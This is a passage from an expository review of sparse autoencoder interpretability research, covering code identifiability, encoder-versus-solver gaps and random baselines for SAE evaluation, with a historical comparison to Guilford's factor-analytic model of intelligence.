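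Nelson and colleagues prove that sparse codes can remain undetermined even when both runs have learned the dictionary perfectly. Their construction puts two pairs of directions in one plane. For example, the first pair could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair with weights of 1, or of the second pair with weights of about 0.75. Both codes reconstruct the activation without error using two active latents, but they share no latents.

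The theorem applies to every continuous encoder that uses this dictionary and activates at most k latents. If the encoder's reconstructions use the plane at all, another continuous encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

The dictionary in the proof is extreme because all its directions lie in a space of only k dimensions. At the size used on Pythia-160M, all 4,096 directions would have to lie in 40 of the 768 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show how unstable the codes of a trained SAE are.

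### A condition that researchers can measure

The restricted isometry property would rule out such pairs, but nobody can check it for every possible set of latents. Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version that covers only the sets that occur. For almost all pairs of inputs, the dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only latents active on at least one of the two inputs.

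To measure this, they compute for a pooled set S

R = (1/|S|) · Σ cos²θᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different latents in S and θᵢⱼ is the angle between their directions. If all the directions are at right angles, R is zero. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 79/768 = 0.10. To save computation, they use one input at a time and take the 80 latents with the largest values before the sparsity rule, since these are the likeliest to interfere with one another. R is an average, whereas the condition depends on the worst combination of latents, so a low value is encouraging but not proof.

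Their second theorem covers two SAEs that both meet the condition. It concludes that the dictionaries and codes agree up to order and sign, with differences that shrink in proportion to the reconstruction error. It also requires varied data:

- For every latent, some two inputs must share that latent and no other.
- Among inputs with the same support, the weights must vary in all k directions.

While translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that the original second requirement was too weak and replaced it. They had help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Lean proof starts from a consequence of the new requirement, and they derive that consequence on paper.

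The first requirement fails if a labrador latent is active only when a dog latent is also active. An absorbed dictionary can meet this requirement, so the theorem could guarantee that every run learns the same absorbed dictionary.

The theorem's accuracy requirement is a greater obstacle. With k = 40, the bound in the proof requires an error below about 1% of an activation's length, even if all the pooled directions are at right angles. The best SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a typical error of about 38%. The theorem explains which properties should help, but it doesn't apply to these SAEs.

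### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps:

1. AbsTopK keeps the k largest weights by absolute value, so weights can be negative. An ordinary TopK SAE often needs two latents with opposite directions to represent one feature.
2. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty on R during training.
3. The multistep version (iSAE-ME) also replaces the encoder. It computes a code, feeds it back through a learned matrix, and repeats this for five steps, so that the weight of each latent can depend on which others are active.

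They also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower solver that does not use the encoder. It picks directions one at a time, like the matching pursuit SAEs in the previous section, but refits the weights of all the chosen directions after each pick.

The first test used artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. In the table, support overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Code difference is the distance between the two codes relative to their average length.

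| Artificial data | Squared error | R | Support overlap (encoder) | Support overlap (solver) | Code difference (encoder) | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.882 | 0.606 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.557 | 0.935 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.558 | 0.933 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.999 |

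Overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.997. The increase at the first step comes partly from the design of the test, in which the true weights are negative as often as positive, so a TopK SAE would need 8,192 latents for these features but has only 4,096. The last step is more informative because AbsTopK and iSAE already had similar dictionaries across runs. The solver obtained nearly the same codes from them, but the one-pass encoder did not. With clustered directions, which are harder to tell apart, overlap still rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

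The penalty on R changed little here because random directions already score about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, where R starts at 0.18, the results are quite different:

| Pythia-160M | Squared error | R | Support overlap (encoder) | Support overlap (solver) | Code difference (encoder) | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
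| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 | 0.797 |

The multistep SAE reconstructed best, but its supports and dictionary were slightly less consistent across runs than those of the plain TopK SAE. Simply allowing negative weights gave the most consistent codes. The penalty on R helped the solver but made the encoder's supports less consistent. On the image model DINOv2, the penalty instead raised the encoder's overlap from 0.52 to 0.59, and the multistep encoder again had the lowest overlap, at 0.36.

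The multistep SAE does better than the TopK SAE on code difference, at 0.30 against 0.49. This measure can disagree with support overlap because support overlap counts a barely active latent as much as a strong one. The multistep SAE's overlap of 0.375 means that about 18 of its 40 active latents have no active partner in the other run. Its code difference of 0.30 implies that these 18 together account for only about 4% of the code's squared length, compared with up to about 12% for the TopK SAE's 17 unpartnered latents. The two multistep runs therefore differ mostly in weak activations.

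Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to training, since the multistep encoder can clearly find accurate codes. But many codes may be almost equally accurate, and a more flexible encoder could produce different ones in each run. Training several encoders on one frozen dictionary would help separate these explanations, because any disagreement would then come from the codes alone.

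More stable codes did not make known properties easier to detect. Sparse probing accuracy, the most reliable of the three scores Chanin tested, was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four SAEs.

### A fast encoder and a proper solver

According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), an SAE's one-pass encoder matches an ideal solver only if it is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best code for every input.

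*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual SAE encoder cannot recover every possible sparse code. The proof assumes that a solver could recover them all and that at least two features can be active at once. In an SAE with 768 inputs, all the latents' values before the sparsity rule are linear functions of the same 768 numbers, so they cannot vary in enough directions to match every sparse code. The theorem doesn't measure how much worse the encoder does than the solver, and the difference could be small on the codes that actually occur.

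Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove a related result for probabilities. In their model, each feature is either present or absent and the activation includes noise. If a feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of the activation's entries gives the correct probability that the feature is present. They compare this to finding wet grass, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. A wet roof makes rain more likely and therefore the sprinkler less likely, even though the sprinkler doesn't wet the roof. Similarly, evidence for one feature should lower the probability of another that would explain the same part of the activation.

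*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures this gap and reports that orthogonal matching pursuit reduced reconstruction error by 15–25% compared with the trained encoder, using the same frozen dictionaries. Lower error doesn't mean the codes are more accurate, though, as the matching pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench showed.

O'Neill and colleagues also compared encoders on GPT-2. The features of an SAE with an extra hidden layer in its encoder were easier to describe than those of an ordinary SAE, with a median score of 0.83 compared with about 0.6. Features from sparse coding with a solver scored about the same as the ordinary SAE's, but O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned that method for data of this size.

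#### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the encoder and the dictionary, using artificial data with up to 10,000 features. They withheld some combinations of features during training, then tested whether a classifier could detect one feature in those combinations. With the true dictionary, a solver gave the classifier about 97% accuracy at every size. With the SAE's dictionary, a solver was hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because the learned directions were wrong. Classical dictionary learning, which uses a solver during training as well as at test time, did well with up to about 500 features but also learned poor directions with 5,000.

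On Gemma-2-2B, the classical method's codes gave 95.8% accuracy on eight text classification tasks, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These tasks did not include withheld combinations, so they don't test for the failure seen on artificial data.

Replacing the encoder after training may be too late to prevent a poor dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues point out that training uses the inferred codes to update the dictionary, so poor codes can lead to a poor dictionary. The iSAE-ME results on artificial data support this, since a better encoder also made the dictionaries nearly identical across runs.

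Vafaii and colleagues' own method, BeFOND, has no encoder and uses a solver throughout training. With 524,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, it matched the sparse probing accuracy of Google's GemmaScope SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, whereas the SAEs were trained on 8 billion. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 latents, while the other methods levelled off.

BeFOND outputs a probability for each latent, much as Bartholomew wanted for factor scores. But it treats these probabilities as independent, so it cannot represent "one of these two latents, but not both". When two codes explain an activation equally well, it may converge on one and assign it too high a probability.

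### Was the feature active on this input?

Suppose an auditor reports that a deception latent was active when a model wrote a particular answer. Even if every training run finds the same direction, the matching latent from another run may not be active on that answer. For the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, an active latent has an active partner in another run only about 57% of the time. For AbsTopK, the figure is about 77%. Similarly, a latent reported as inactive may have an active partner in another run.

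Strong activations are probably safer evidence than weak ones, since the multistep SAE's runs differed mostly in their small weights. An auditor who counts any non-zero weight as a detection is including the weights that are least stable across runs.

She can check a single activation without retraining the SAE. This is a version of the displacement test from pollution research:

1. Delete the latent from the code and record how much the error rises.
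2. Keep the latent at zero, but let a solver choose a new code from all the other latents, with the same limit on how many may be active.
3. Compare the two errors.

If the new code removes most of the added error, other latents can explain the activation about as well, and she has little reason to say this one was active. If the error stays high, the claim that it was active is stronger but not proven, because a solver can't try every combination of latents and may have missed a good one.

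In the example with two pairs of directions, deleting one latent of the first pair from the code for (1, 1) leaves an error of 1. The solver can then switch to the second pair, which brings the error back to zero. The auditor can't tell which pair was active, but she can tell that the activation has a component in their plane, because this is true under both codes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in real SAEs reflect subspaces that recur across runs, so for these latents too, a claim about a subspace may be safer than a claim about one latent, though it is less specific.

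## Guilford's 120 abilities and the good fit of random theories

Spearman explained test scores with one general factor. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford rejected that idea and divided intelligence into 120 separate abilities, a scheme he called the structure of intellect. Each ability combines one operation, one kind of content and one kind of product:

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
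| Operation (5) | cognition, memory, evaluation, convergent production (finding the one right answer), divergent production (finding many possible answers) |
| Content (4) | figural, symbolic, semantic, behavioural |
| Product (6) | units, classes, relations, systems, transformations, implications |

*A Confirmatory Factor Analysis of Selected Factors of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model* (Butler, 1990) explains how tests fit into this scheme. In the Block Rotation test, for example, people look at a picture of a block and choose the picture that shows the same block rotated. This test measures cognition of figural transformations. Guilford's group ran about 40 factor analyses between 1949 and 1969 to support the scheme. Guilford later split figural content into visual and auditory, and memory into recording and retention, which raised the number of abilities to 180.

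### Rotating factors towards a theory

Guilford's group at first rotated factors by hand, but had trouble finding meaningful factors that they could replicate. They then adopted a method that Norman Cliff published in 1966. The researcher writes down a target table B with the loadings that the theory predicts, such as 1 for a test on the ability it should measure and 0 everywhere else. A computer takes the unrotated loadings A and finds the rotation T that minimises

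‖AT − B‖².

Psychologists call this Procrustes rotation, after the robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit his bed.

Since no rotation changes the fit, the only support for the theory is the similarity between the rotated loadings and the target. But the computer chose the rotation to maximize that similarity.

A rotation of m uncorrelated factors has m(m − 1)/2 free angles. One later reanalysis used 35 of Guilford's tests to measure 11 abilities, so a computer could adjust 55 angles to produce 35 large loadings.

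A calculation shows how much this freedom matters. Suppose 35 tests have random loadings on 11 factors, which together explain 60% of each test's variance, and someone makes up a theory by randomly assigning about three tests to each factor. Before rotation, about 10% of the tests load above 0.30, a common cut-off, on their assigned factor. After the rotation that best fits the theory, the average loading on the assigned factor is about 0.38, and more than 60% of the tests pass the cut-off, so most of the random theory's predictions seem correct.

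Factors that are allowed to correlate are even easier to fit, because each can be aligned with its own tests. If three tests correlate at 0.3 with one another, and the factors again explain 60% of their variance, a single factor can correlate with each of the three at √((0.6 + 2 × 0.3)/3) = 0.63.

### Horn and Knapp's random theories

John Horn, the inventor of parallel analysis, showed in 1967 that a psychologist can rotate factors from random data to agree with a theory and interpret them convincingly. In 1973, he and J. R. Knapp tested random theories on data from Guilford's own studies, using Procrustes rotation to fit the factors to randomly drawn targets instead of Guilford's. The random theories received about as much support as Guilford's. According to Butler, Horn and Knapp concluded that factor analysis supported Guilford's theory no better than it supported other theories of mental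 ability.

They recommended reporting both the share of predicted loadings that the analysis finds and the share of all large loadings that the theory did not predict. In the calculation above, each test would have one or two large loadings on the wrong factors, so about two thirds of all large loadings would be unpredicted. Reporting only the first share would hide this.

Guilford published a reply in 1974, and Horn and Knapp answered with *Thirty Wrongs Do Not Make a Right*. Guilford had good reason to use targets, since rotation by hand had not given him stable factors. The success of random theories means that his loadings would probably have matched the target well even if his theory had been false, but it does not prove that the theory was false.

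A theory's score is therefore evidence for it only if it beats the scores of random theories with the same freedom to fit. Comparing it with one random theory is not enough, because some will score well by luck. A theory no better than the random ones would have a 1% chance of beating 99 of them. Parallel analysis applies the same rule to eigenvalues.

Some scores pass such a test. Raymond Cattell compared measurements of balls, a data set with a known structure, with two largely random tables that had the same basic parameters. He rotated each data set to get as many near-zero loadings as possible. The ball data gave significantly more near-zero loadings than the random tables, and searches from different starting positions agreed more closely on the solution.

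### What survived of Guilford's model

Later researchers tested the model with confirmatory factor analysis, which removes the freedom to rotate. They set the loadings that should be zero to zero, then checked how well the model reproduced the correlations. With 35 tests, 11 correlated factors and one loading per test, 125 free parameters have to reproduce 630 variances and covariances, so a wrong theory can easily fail.

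Butler describes a 1987 study by Khattab, Hocevar and Michael that used these numbers of tests and factors. They included a randomly generated theory among the models they compared, and concluded that Guilford's 11 abilities could be told apart. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) compared models on seven of Guilford's data sets. Models with uncorrelated factors did not fit, but with correlated factors, Guilford's model fitted better than the alternative. By then, Guilford no longer insisted that abilities were uncorrelated.

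Butler reanalysed three more of Guilford's data sets and also found support for the version with correlated factors. But the data also supported models that add broader factors above the narrow ones, including models with a general factor, so a good fit did not distinguish Guilford's theory from these alternatives. Other reanalyses had trouble separating cognition from convergent production.

The idea of divergent production outlasted the full list of abilities. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* traces much of the interest in creativity research to a speech Guilford gave in 1950 and reports that studies consistently find only modest correlations between creativity and intelligence.

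### Good explanations of untrained models

SAE researchers often rely on automated interpretability scores, for which language models both write and test the descriptions of latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared these scores with a random baseline. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

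- the model before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that the same word never has the same input twice

On the largest model, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of the first three altered versions, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also similar in many settings. In smaller models, the trained network had a clearer advantage. Earlier researchers had found a clear difference between trained and random networks when they studied one-layer networks and networks trained on chess.

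The control also shows how a weak baseline can mislead. If it had been the only comparison Heap and colleagues made, automated interpretability would have appeared to pass easily.

Random networks can produce describable latents because they keep much of the structure of their input. In a random network, the word "dog" still has its own input vector, and a latent that is active only on "dog" is easy to describe. More generally, if an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the sparse code z. In small experiments, random networks with a nonlinear step also made their inputs easier to represent sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

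The descriptions may therefore be accurate, but they describe the text rather than anything the model learned. To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured token entropy, which is zero if a latent is active on only one token and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way. High entropy alone is not enough to show learning, because the control's latents also had high entropy but were almost impossible to describe. Latents that are active on many different tokens and can still be described accurately are better evidence.

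### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change, so training can adjust only the encoder and the offsets.
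- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and never change. Training can adjust only the thresholds for activation and the dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test replaces some latent values for one word with those for another. For example, if "Paris" is given values from "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

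The headline figures come from different baselines, as these results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with 1 latent | Probing with 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

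The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on interpretability and editing, and the SAE with a frozen decoder came closest to it on probing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only about a quarter of the way from the baseline to the trained SAE's score. Only the soft-frozen SAE fully matched the trained one.

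#### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

Each latent in a soft-frozen SAE must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37°. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying that close to any of the starting directions, so the SAE can't represent it exactly with one latent. A single latent can still represent part of the feature. One that starts at right angles to the feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, and the one that starts nearest can reach about 0.67. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

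This learned part seems to matter for editing. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68 with tighter limits of 0.9 and 0.95, and to 0.56 with the directions completely frozen. The score for probing with one latent hardly depended on the limit, staying between 0.64 and 0.67. The soft-frozen result is therefore good evidence that an SAE can score well without closely matching the true features, but weaker evidence that it can do so without learning anything about them.

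#### Can random directions carry real information?

Random latents probably match concepts because the language model's activations already contain information about those concepts, and a random direction picks up a little of it. If texts about sport have similar activations, for example, some random directions will separate them from other texts fairly well. In the frozen-decoder SAE, the encoder can also learn when each latent should be active, even though the latent's direction is random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, but luck alone would not help on new examples.

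The frozen decoder in the table is not completely random either, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariances as real activations. This concentrates the directions where the activations vary most. When they drew directions evenly from all possible ones, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

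A good probing score can thus reflect real information without showing that the SAE found the model's own components.

### High explained variance with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active per input. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity level. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match, while TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

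The TopK result shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three types didn't fail because the problem was impossible to solve. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions.

When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. According to the formula for the data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most features and still reconstruct much of the data.

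On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK SAEs also scored close to the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage comes from the simplified artificial data. That doesn't follow, because the frozen baselines give reason to doubt the Gemma scores. TopK SAEs might recover more true features on Gemma without scoring better. The advantage may still depend on training settings, since Matryoshka SAEs came last in Korznikov and colleagues' run of SynthSAEBench but were best at recovery in the benchmark's original results.

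### Measures that separate trained from random

Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained SAEs and frozen versions, using three layers from two language models and three seeds each. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the trained SAE was significantly better, along with the results for trained and random language models.

| Measure | Trained or random language model | Trained or frozen SAE |
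|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | little difference in larger models | little difference from soft-frozen, clear difference from frozen encoder |
| Explained variance | similar in many settings | trained better in 30 of 30 |
| Sparse probing with 1 latent | not tested | trained better in 21 of 30 |
| Causal editing | not tested | trained better in 20 of 30 |
| Token entropy | clear difference, especially in later layers | not tested |
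| Agreement between runs | clear difference | not tested |

With only three seeds, a real difference may not reach significance, so these counts do not show that the frozen SAEs were equally good in the remaining cases.

Explained variance most reliably separates trained SAEs from frozen ones, but on the artificial data it can be high even when an SAE has missed most of the features. An SAE must therefore beat a random baseline, but beating it isn't enough to show that the SAE has found the features.

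Agreement between runs is a promising test because Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a random GPT-2 than in a trained one. It should also detect a soft-frozen dictionary. If two runs start from different random directions and each turns a latent towards the same feature as far as soft-freezing allows, the two latents will have a cosine of only about 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues started all their SAEs from the same directions, so this test would require new runs that start from different ones.
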